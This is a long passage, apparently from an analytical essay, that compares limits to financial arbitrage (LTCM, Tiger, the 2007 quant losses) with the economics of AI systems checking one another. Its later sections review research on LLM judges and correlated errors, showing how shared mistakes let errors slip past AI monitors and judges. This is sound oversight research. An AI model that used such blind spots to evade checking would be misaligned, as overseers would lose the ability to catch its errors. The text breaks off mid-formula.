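Withdrawals by investors did matter at other firms. LTCM's success had led banks and hedge funds to copy its trades, and most of these funds did not lock up investors' money for long. A Salomon manager told MacKenzie that the funds sold positions they knew to be good because they expected clients to leave after a loss of about 15 per cent. Inside the banks, senior managers withdrew capital from their own traders. Salomon had closed its American arbitrage desk in July, after the desk lost about $200 million, and had its positions sold by a department that would not bear the losses from selling too fast. Each sale lowered the value of similar positions elsewhere, including LTCM's.

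MacKenzie tested whether these copied trades mattered or whether the general rush to safety explains everything. One test uses swap spreads, the gap between the fixed interest rate on a type of contract between banks and the yield on a similar government bond. A rush to safety should widen them in every country, whereas forced selling by LTCM's imitators should widen them most where LTCM had bet that they would narrow. Between early summer and September 1998, they widened by 0.40 percentage points in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, where LTCM had made that bet. They widened by 0.06 in France, where it had bet the other way, and by 0.07 in Japan, where it had no overall bet. The pattern fits the forced-selling account well, though the data cover only a few countries and come from the firm that LTCM's partners later set up.

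### Who rescued the fund, and what became of the trades

Traders with independent money eventually appeared. On 23 September a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered $250 million for the whole fund and gave it about an hour to decide. LTCM said it could not get its investors' approval in time. That evening fourteen banks and brokerage firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had brought them together but lent nothing. The firms had more reason to join than a bargain hunter would, because they were among LTCM's largest creditors and trading partners and expected a bankruptcy to cost them more than the rescue.

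The earlier investors and partners kept the remaining 10 per cent, about $400 million. The rescuers had committed their money for three years but got it back sooner, according to the GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), a letter from the American government's audit office to three senators. LTCM repaid them in stages and returned the last of their investment on 16 December 1999. By then it had sold its positions in an orderly way. The Royal Dutch premium disappeared in the spring of 2001. LTCM had been right about that trade, but the profit would have arrived two and a half years after its money ran out.

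The case supports the model's central claim that funding can shrink just when a bet has become more attractive. It also matches the paper's warning that lenders may force more sales than investors do, since the paper counts borrowing capacity as part of an arbitrageur's resources. The case can't show how much harm disappointed investors would have done by themselves. A fund with no debt and a three-year lock-up could probably have kept its Royal Dutch trade through the crisis.

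MacKenzie thinks leverage explains too little, and compares blaming it with blaming a plane crash on the plane's having left the ground. Without borrowing, trades like LTCM's would have earned too little to be worth making, and the five largest American investment banks also had assets averaging 27 times their capital at the end of 1998. But a bank has other income to draw on when trades go wrong, as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets points out, and the group thought that LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a large dealer's trading portfolio. MacKenzie also compares LTCM's crisis with the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when investors again rushed to safety and LTCM's successor came through unharmed. But the successor had borrowed less and fewer firms held the same trades, so the comparison doesn't settle how much leverage mattered.

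For AI, evidence about withdrawals is more relevant than evidence about loans, because a checker may have impatient customers and backers but seldom has lenders who can demand collateral the same day.

### What withdrawals do by themselves

Mutual funds are a useful case because most borrow little or nothing. Coval and Stafford studied the tenth of mutual funds that had the most client money withdrawn each quarter, and the shares that these funds sold most heavily relative to normal trading. Gromb and Vayanos report that those shares did 7.9 per cent worse than expected over the quarter of the sales and the one before, then 6.1 per cent better than expected over the following year. The recovery suggests that the sales had pushed prices below value and that other buyers were slow to correct them. Many of these funds had probably never set out to correct a price, so the study shows how withdrawals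 can affect prices, but not whether investors lose funding for betting correctly against an error.

Hedge funds fit the model more closely. Franzoni's lecture notes *Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) summarise a study by Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi, which found that hedge funds cut their holdings of American shares by 12 per cent in the worst quarters of 2007 and by 31 per cent in those of 2008. Client withdrawals statistically account for 43 per cent of this selling, and withdrawals and borrowing together for 78 per cent. So withdrawals did a good deal of harm in that crisis, and borrowing again made it worse.

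The notes also describe Tiger, a hedge fund that refused to follow other investors into technology shares in the late 1990s and had none left by June 1999. Its returns fell behind, clients took out large sums, and it closed in March 2000, the month technology shares began to collapse. Tiger lost its funding because it did worse than rivals who owned the overpriced shares, and this comparison with competitors makes it a closer parallel to a dissenting AI checker than LTCM is.

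### An AI checker that disagrees with its rivals

In a hypothetical case, five checkers sell reviews of AI advice to employers, who want to know which assistants their staff can trust. One of them, Alder, correctly tells its clients that savers have sixty days to move a pension. In spring one other checker accepts the wrong figure of ninety days, and by autumn three do.

The clients will not know who is right until the tax bills arrive. Meanwhile they score each checker by how many of the other four agree with it. Alder's score on this question falls from three out of four in spring to one out of four in autumn. In spring it has 100 clients, each paying for 20 published tests a month, or 2,000 in total. By autumn a fifth of the clients have left and it can afford 1,600. It also has three mistaken rivals to refute instead of one, so it has about 533 tests for each, down from 2,000.

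A client with no other information may do well to leave an expert who disagrees with most of the others, because the lone expert is often wrong. Investors who abandon a fund after a loss reason the same way.

Forced selling has a counterpart here too. One other checker still reports sixty, and it is also losing clients. If those losses lead it to switch to ninety, Alder's score falls to zero even though Alder's work has not changed, and Alder's remaining clients have even more reason to leave.

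Checkers that bet against an error lose their funding only if clients cannot check the answer themselves in time, so this does not happen with formal proofs. The error must also have spread to most of their rivals. When checkers make different mistakes, the majority is usually right on any given question, so scoring by agreement mainly hurts the checkers that are wrong.

The disagreement must also have a large effect on the score. Suppose clients compared checkers on 1,000 questions and the rivals made the same error on 20 of them. A checker that was right every time would still agree with the others on 98 per cent, and few clients would leave over the other 2 per cent. A checker that reviews only pension advice, or that builds its reputation on challenging popular answers, is much more vulnerable. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs are vulnerable in a similar way, because they specialise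 in one market and cannot offset a loss there with gains elsewhere.

Finally, the checker must depend on those clients' money. A checking team inside a large company, or one with a grant that runs for several years, could keep reporting sixty until the tax bills arrived. Even Alder, which has no margin to pay, can keep its old tests online and repeat the correct figure at almost no cost, but it loses the ability to produce new evidence and an audience for it.

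### Evidence from rewarding agreement

Nobody seems to have documented a real AI checker that lost customers or budget because it disagreed with its rivals. The closest evidence concerns test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. This makes similar answers more likely in future.

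*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a correct answer gets no reward if it appears in only a minority of attempts, however good its reasoning. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the risk that this kind of training reinforces a mistaken majority until the correct answer dies out. The loop resembles the one in Shleifer and Vishny's model, with reward in place of funding. An answer that does badly in one round receives less support and so does worse in the next.

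When a model favours the wrong answer, taking more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 100 attempts has at least an 86 per cent chance of being wrong, according to the paper's formula. With 300 attempts, the chance is above 99 per cent. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the same figures apply to the chance that the majority is right.

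Agreement still works well as a reward on average. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report that rewarding the majority answer raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models in tests on seven models and five benchmarks. Their own method, which uses how the attempts relate to one another instead of just counting them, raised it by 21.7 points. The majority must have been right often enough in these tests for the good rewards to outweigh the bad ones. *TRUER* (2026) examines questions where the majority was wrong. When a model made 32 attempts at each question, the majority answer to some questions was wrong even though the attempts included a correct one. On a set of maths problems, further training did not reliably make the rewards more accurate.

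All these attempts come from a single model with no competitors, customers or budget. The experiments support one step in the Alder example, that a score based on agreement can penalise a correct minority. They don't show whether real clients score checkers this way, or whether a checker would lose enough income to stop it from reporting errors.

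## What checking a rival costs and who pays for it

Even a checker whose clients never leave has to decide whether a rival's mistakes are worth looking for. The search costs money even if it turns up nothing, and most of the benefit of exposing an error goes to people who did not pay for the search.

### Why some errors survive

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz set out the underlying problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If it costs money to find out what a share is worth, but the share's price always reflects everything informed traders have found out, a trader who has done no research can learn its value from the price and do just as well as one who paid for research, so nobody pays. But if nobody does research, the price reflects none, and the first trader to do some can make a profit, so the market can't settle in either state.

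The market can settle in between if other things also move the price, such as random changes in how many shares are for sale. The price then reveals only part of what the informed traders know. More traders pay for research until the advantage only just covers the cost. The price stays slightly wrong, and the profit from that remaining error pays for the research.

Suppose that checking one of a rival's answers costs $100 and exposing an error earns the checker $5,000. Checking answers at random breaks even when one in 50 is wrong, so checkers would stop once the error rate fell below 2 per cent. If a check cost $10, they would stop at 0.2 per cent. Cheaper checks leave fewer errors, but checkers would earn nothing if there were no errors left to find.

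Unlike those traders, a checker normally has to publish a finding to earn anything from it, and its competitors can then use it for free.

### One company pays and everyone gains

The pension example shows how thinly the gains from checking a rival can be spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of the four rivals would have to spend $60,000 to prove that the market leader regularly gives the wrong deadline and get the public to listen. If it spends the money, 20,000 savers avoid an average tax bill of $500, and 3,000 people leave the market leader. The four rivals split these 3,000 customers equally and make $40 from each customer.

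| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost to the rival that exposes the error | $60,000 |
| Gain to that rival, from 750 new customers | $30,000 |
| Gain to the other three rivals together | $90,000 |
| Gain to savers | $10,000,000 |

The savers gain more than 160 times what the work costs, but the company that does it loses $30,000. A single rival would have collected all $120,000 and so had a financial reason to publish. With two rivals, a company that exposed the error would break even, and with three or more it would lose money.

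If the four rivals split the bill, each would pay $15,000 and come out ahead. But if one refused, the other three could pay $20,000 each and still make $10,000, while the fourth kept its full $30,000. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding. The savers could cover the whole cost for $3 each, but they don't know they have the wrong deadline, and anyone who did know would no longer need the checker.

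A bounty of a little over $30,000 would make the exposure worthwhile, and publicity can too. In June 2026 the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found six new flaws in curl, more than twice as many as the nearest competing product. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on more than 30 billion devices by AISLE's count. The fixes protect everyone who uses curl, and AISLE gets an advertisement. Publicity probably works best as an incentive for impressive finds in famous software, since correcting a wrong pension deadline would attract less attention.

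### Compute

With enough computing power, an AI model can now do a great deal of checking. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

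The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but doubling the key size to restore the lost security would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Wetmore (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that Anthropic told the designers in June and they withdrew the scheme.

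Every step from error to correction worked here, but HAWK was an unusually favourable case. Its designers had published the specification so that others could attack it, and NIST ran its contest to find such flaws before anyone relied on the scheme. Anthropic could show that the attack worked by running it in full. It also had a reason to pay that had little to do with signatures, since the result demonstrated what its model could do.

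A large AI company can easily spend $100,000, but that is more than three times what the pension checker stood to gain. Smaller groups can afford much less. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges, used three commercial models and stopped running a fourth because of the cost.

### Trusted answers

A checker also needs a trusted answer to compare against. For the pension deadline, a copy of the law is enough. For open-ended questions, trusted answers usually come from experts, who are expensive and hard to hire again. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, points out that adding newer models becomes infeasible once an organisation loses access to the experts who judged the earlier ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 sets of code in the test, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled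 the other 39.

One way to reduce the number of expert labels needed is to let an AI judge mark most of the answers and use a few expert labels to correct the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing its bias can cut the number of expert labels by more than half.

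The standard method works as follows. The judge marks a very large number of answers as right or wrong, and experts mark a small random sample of similar answers, which the judge marks too. The sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the estimate of the model's accuracy corrects for it:

estimate = average judge score + average of (expert score − judge score)

Collecting more judge scores costs little and can make the first average as precise as needed. The second average depends on the expert labels, so it limits the precision of the whole estimate. With the best weighting, the estimate needs only 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as it would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using only these scores can do better. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when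 the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges is right.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes when it marks the answers. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly flags 100 correct ones. The 800 answers it doesn't flag are then all correct, but so are half of the 200 it flags, and only an expert can tell which.

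Without the judge, the variance of a single expert score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With the judge, only the flagged fifth of the answers remain uncertain, and the average variance falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. The experts therefore need to mark only 56 per cent as many answers. To estimate the model's error rate to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, they would mark about 480 instead of 860. If the judge missed 50 of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged 50 right ones, it would save them only a fifth of the work.

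The limit also applies to better systems. If the model and the judge each made mistakes on only 1 per cent of the questions, the experts would still have to mark slightly more than half as many answers, because the failures the judge was supposed to count would become rarer along with its own mistakes.

A weak judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every model under test correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers then counts as a mistake, so models with more correct answers score lower and the ranking is exactly reversed.

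In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the possible saving was below half in almost every case and often much smaller. With right-or-wrong marking, the only exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the possible saving, but it was still below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old now, but the proof does not depend on which models are involved.

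The limit depends on the judge being no better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could, at best, cut the number of expert labels needed to a quarter. Some answers are also much easier to check than to produce. The proof assumes that the experts label a random sample. In the example above, experts who looked only at flagged answers would save far more time, but they would need trusted labels to establish that the judge had missed nothing.

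The theorem probably applies to close competitors, because none is much more accurate than the others. But it concerns how often a model is wrong, and proving a single error takes much less evidence. A rival needs only one trusted answer to show that the ninety-day deadline is wrong, but it needs hundreds to show that the market leader gets a tenth of its financial advice wrong.

Trusted labels are needed to tell whether a judge's preference is a bias or a sign of quality. AI judges often favour long answers, for example, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested an adjustment for length on a dataset called Nectar. The adjustment lowered the share of the top two answers that the method found from 58 to 52 per cent. In the reference ranking, which itself came from GPT-4, the better answers tended to be longer.

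### Human attention

Anthropic's cryptography project also produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found it in a week, again for about $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Neither was an expert in cryptography, and a specialist might have been quicker. But people had to follow the argument, because the attack needs an impossibly large amount of data and could not simply be run like the one on HAWK.

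The maintainers of curl have faced the same imbalance on a larger scale. In 2025 they received three or four security reports a week, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. A team of seven assessed them. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says each report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. curl paid a bounty for real flaws, which gave people a reason to look for them but also to have an AI write a report and submit it unchecked. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened.

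According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg tried asking reporters on a form whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. curl also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. The bounty had dealt with the free-rider problem among finders, but the maintainers still had to judge every claim, including the false ones.

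Then the reports improved, but they also took more work to handle. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April false reports were no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and around 15 or 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but a plausible report about a real defect takes longer to check, and ignoring it may leave users exposed. During one period in October, Stenberg counted about ten new reports a day. If each took four hours of work, they would have occupied five of the seven people full-time.

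In November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. By a looser standard the scanner did well, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic paid only for the scan. The maintainers had to assess all 45 reports, and two weeks later eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

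Since late October curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can share the work when attention is scarce. This puts curl's users at slightly more risk, because attackers have a little longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that risk because he sees no way around it.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have adopted new rules that make it harder to submit papers. The 2025 and 2026 conferences drew about 800 papers each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665. That is about 17 for each of the 99 members of the programme committee, although they can call on outside reviewers. In explaining the rules, the organisers blame AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them.

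STOC now limits each author to five submissions, requires authors to give their names, and requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper in which an author explains it. Making the video takes the author's time, but reviewers don't have to watch it. If they do, they may reject the paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

That makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear authors discuss their work. Applied to error reports, the same rule would throw out true ones. Someone who uses an AI to find a real flaw in curl may be unable to explain it, and the flaw is no less dangerous for that. (A computer can check a formal proof without taking up a reviewer's time, but few error reports come in that form.)

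### Seeing an error without being able to act on it

In March 2000 a 3Com share cost less than the 1.525 Palm shares its owner was due to receive. A trader could in principle buy one 3Com share for about $82 and sell 1.525 borrowed Palm shares for about $145, a practice called short selling. Once 3Com had distributed its Palm shares, the trader could use them to repay the loan, keep the $63 difference and still own a share in the rest of 3Com.

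Palm shares were hard to borrow. 3Com had sold only 5 per cent of its stake, so only the buyers of that portion had any to lend. Lamont and Thaler concluded that the wrong price lasted because traders could not borrow enough shares, or could do so only at a very high cost. Traders could easily buy 3Com without selling Palm, but that was a bet on 3Com's own price and did not push Palm's down.

Anyone who already owned Palm shares could have acted without borrowing any, by selling at $95.06 and buying 3Com instead, which worked out at less than $54 for each Palm share. Gromb and Vayanos suggest that these investors may not have been sophisticated enough to see the opportunity. Many of the investors who did notice the error could not act on it.

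Reporting a flaw in curl posed a similar problem in July 2026, when the exhausted maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Someone who found a flaw could wait until August or post it on the public bug tracker, where attackers would also see it. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) made an exception for customers with paid support contracts, so companies could buy a private channel.

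No commercial users signed new contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, infers that they were not worried. They may also have hoped that somebody else would pay, as in the pension example, and the lack of new contracts fits either explanation. The closure seems to have held back fewer reports than the maintainers feared. They received seven in the first week after reopening, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 8 August. Some finders may have given up before then.

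A company that notices a rival assistant's mistake is better off than a short seller with no shares to borrow, because it can at least publish what it finds. It can collect wrong answers about the pension deadline, but only the market leader's logs would show whether 200 savers or 20,000 have received one, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to step in. Only the market leader can contact those savers before day sixty. Like the owners of Palm shares, the market leader could correct the error cheaply, but it may not have noticed the error and has little reason to look for it.

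Anyone could inspect HAWK's specification, curl's code and the STOC papers. STOC required papers to be public, partly so that reviewers could put them into AI tools without breaching confidentiality. The companies behind the leading commercial assistants publish neither their models nor users' conversations with them, so checking one of those assistants is likely to cost a rival more than the checks in these cases did.

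## When the checkers make the same mistake

Adding more checkers helps only if some of them notice what the others miss. In August 2007, a group of hedge funds lost heavily within a few days because they had independently come to hold much the same positions.

These quantitative funds use computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. The two sides roughly balance, so a general rise or fall in share prices should hardly affect them. The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and shorts the ones that did best, betting that part of the move will reverse. With positions worth eight times its capital, it would have had these returns:

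| Date | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.67% |

The American market as a whole rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) collect press reports of real losses. One Highbridge fund was down 18 per cent for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week.

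Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed out its portfolio, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted, and both moves hurt anyone with the same positions. Other funds then hit their own loss limits and did the same, which caused further losses. The follow-up uses records of individual trades to trace a first wave of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August. It also finds signs that traders who normally take the other side of such sales pulled back from 8 August. Khandani and Lo call all of this tentative because they had no access to the funds' own records.

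The funds held similar positions partly because they had studied the same historical prices and found the same patterns. Many also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk. The strategy had also become crowded. Its average daily return without borrowing fell from 0.57 per cent in 1998 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, and funds borrowed more to make up the difference. In August 1998, while LTCM was collapsing, the simulated strategy had shown no strain.

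The funds shared beliefs about which shares were cheap and a need to sell when prices moved against them. Friday's rebound suggests that the beliefs were still sound and that the forced selling caused the losses. The daily returns of a simulated fund that kept its positions all week add up to a loss of only 1.72 per cent.

Among AI checkers, forced selling matters only if clients punish dissent, as Alder's did. Shared beliefs, however, can stop a correction from starting. If the funds had all made the same mistake about a share, none would have traded against the error. Likewise, assistants that learned "ninety days" from the same web page have no reason to correct one another.

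### How often two checkers miss the same error

False agreement happens when two systems accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often it happens:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second systems accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors coincide only as often as they would by chance. The first term is the overlap due to chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

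Suppose one assistant accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a better one accepts 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better assistant accepts 50. The weaker assistant can expose one of these errors only if it rejects that same claim.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the better assistant's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
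| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 0% |

A moderate correlation of 0.3 therefore hides about half of the errors. But a checker with a lower correlation can still be worse if it makes more errors. Suppose the first assistant, with its 10 per cent error rate, instead had a checker with a correlation of only 0.1 that accepts 20 per cent of false claims. The two would both accept 3.2 per cent of false claims, compared with 2.5 per cent for the more accurate checker with a correlation of 0.3.

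Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on claims from five datasets, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They looked at the models' answers and also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones by a model's internal activity. They compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using two types of probe:

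| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, choosing a checker from another family lowered the correlation but barely changed how often the pair missed the same error. With the second type, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a drop of this size would lower false agreement by roughly one percentage point. The rate of false agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, even the drop in correlation was no longer statistically clear.

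On average, the second probe exposed about 40 per cent of the better probe's errors. The models' ordinary answers did worse, with false agreement of 13.3 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for the first type of probe, after an adjustment that made both call claims true equally often. The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

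Gorbett and colleagues also found that they could prove some shared errors exist, without knowing the right answers, by asking each system about a claim and its opposite. If two assistants both accept "savers have at least 75 days" and "savers have fewer than 75 days", they must share an error, because one of those claims is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30 and 78 per cent of false agreements, depending on the dataset.

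The test misses assistants that are consistently wrong. Two assistants that accept the first claim and reject the second look the same to the test as two that have the right answer. The researchers prove that it is impossible to count such errors from the verdicts alone. Two well-trained assistants that both believe the deadline is ninety days would probably pass.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

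Two studies from 2025 suggest that as AI models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. In both sets, more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

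Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly are both marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. These questions make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of better models. They could therefore exaggerate the trend, though they seem unlikely to explain agreement as high as 60 per cent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and accounts for each model's confidence in each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose from the weakest group to the strongest. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the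 trend.

They also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

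Shared errors could explain much of this apparent favouritism. A judge that would make the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark that mistake as correct, and it will do this most often for the models most like itself.

Greater accuracy reduces false agreement between assistants, while more similar errors increase it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two assistants each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They falsely agree on 3.7 per cent of all false claims. If their successors each accept only 2 per cent but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, false agreement falls to about 1 per cent. Users are better off because they meet far fewer errors, but each assistant now misses 51 per cent of the other's errors, up from 37 per cent.

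### Nine judges and their votes

With more than two checkers, users could follow the majority. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer from 100 people.

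The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would count as fewer than 2.6 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

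The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. By Kohli's estimate, nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. The results for the 1,000 items divide up as follows:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 290 |
| Majority right, at least one judge wrong | 430 |
| Majority wrong, at least one judge right | 229 |
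| All nine judges wrong | 51 |

The two middle figures follow from the majority's accuracy and are approximate because a fixed rule broke ties on 11 items. The majority was wrong on about 280 items. On about 229 of those, or four in five, at least one judge gave the right answer.

Detection therefore failed less often than the majority vote did, but nobody could tell which dissenters to believe. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right 63 per cent of the time, so a user who always sided against it would have done worse. Some of the correct dissents must also have been luck, since there were only three possible answers. When Kohli gave more weight to the more accurate judges, using weights fitted on known answers, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

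However, the judges could reply with only one word. In a real dispute over the pension deadline, the one assistant that says "sixty" could quote the law, and a user who read it would have a good reason to ignore the other eight. Kohli's experiment measures how much a vote loses when judges make similar errors, but it doesn't test how much of that loss a good argument could recover.

The 51 items that every judge got wrong are a worse problem. On 29 of them, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to alert anyone to the error. If the judges' errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. No weighting of their votes can produce the right answer on any of the 51, just as no weighting of the drug makers' models could remove a bias they all shared.

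The sentences came from a collection made to study disagreement between people, so some of these "errors" are arguable. But when Kohli looked only at the 179 items on which at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel of models was still worth only 2.67 effective votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of people. The estimate for people is rougher than the one for models because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and draws ten answers per item from the pool.

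Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem here either. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

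The all-wrong rate is the share of questions on which every system in a group is wrong. It was 5.1 per cent for Kohli's judges. A method that picks one of the group's answers, by vote or any other rule, can't be right more often than one minus this rate.

The correlation between pairs of systems does not reveal the all-wrong rate. Suppose that two groups of three systems each answer 100 questions:

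| Number of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each system gets wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Each pair gets wrong together | 2 | 2 |
| All three get wrong | 2 | 0 |

In group A, all three systems get the same two questions wrong. In group B, each pair of systems gets its own two questions wrong, and the third system gets those right. Every pair in both groups has an error correlation of 0.11, so the groups look equally good if you compare only pairs. But every question in group B gets a right answer from at least one system, while in group A two questions in 100 get none.

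Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, a rate of 5.2 per cent. Chen then calculated the expected rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using a standard statistical model that makes no special allowance for questions every model gets wrong. It predicted 2.1 per cent, or 2.3 per cent in a version that used each pair's own correlation.

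A simple alternative is that some questions defeat every model, while on all others the models fail independently. If π is the share of questions that defeat everyone and α is each model's failure rate on the rest, then for m models:

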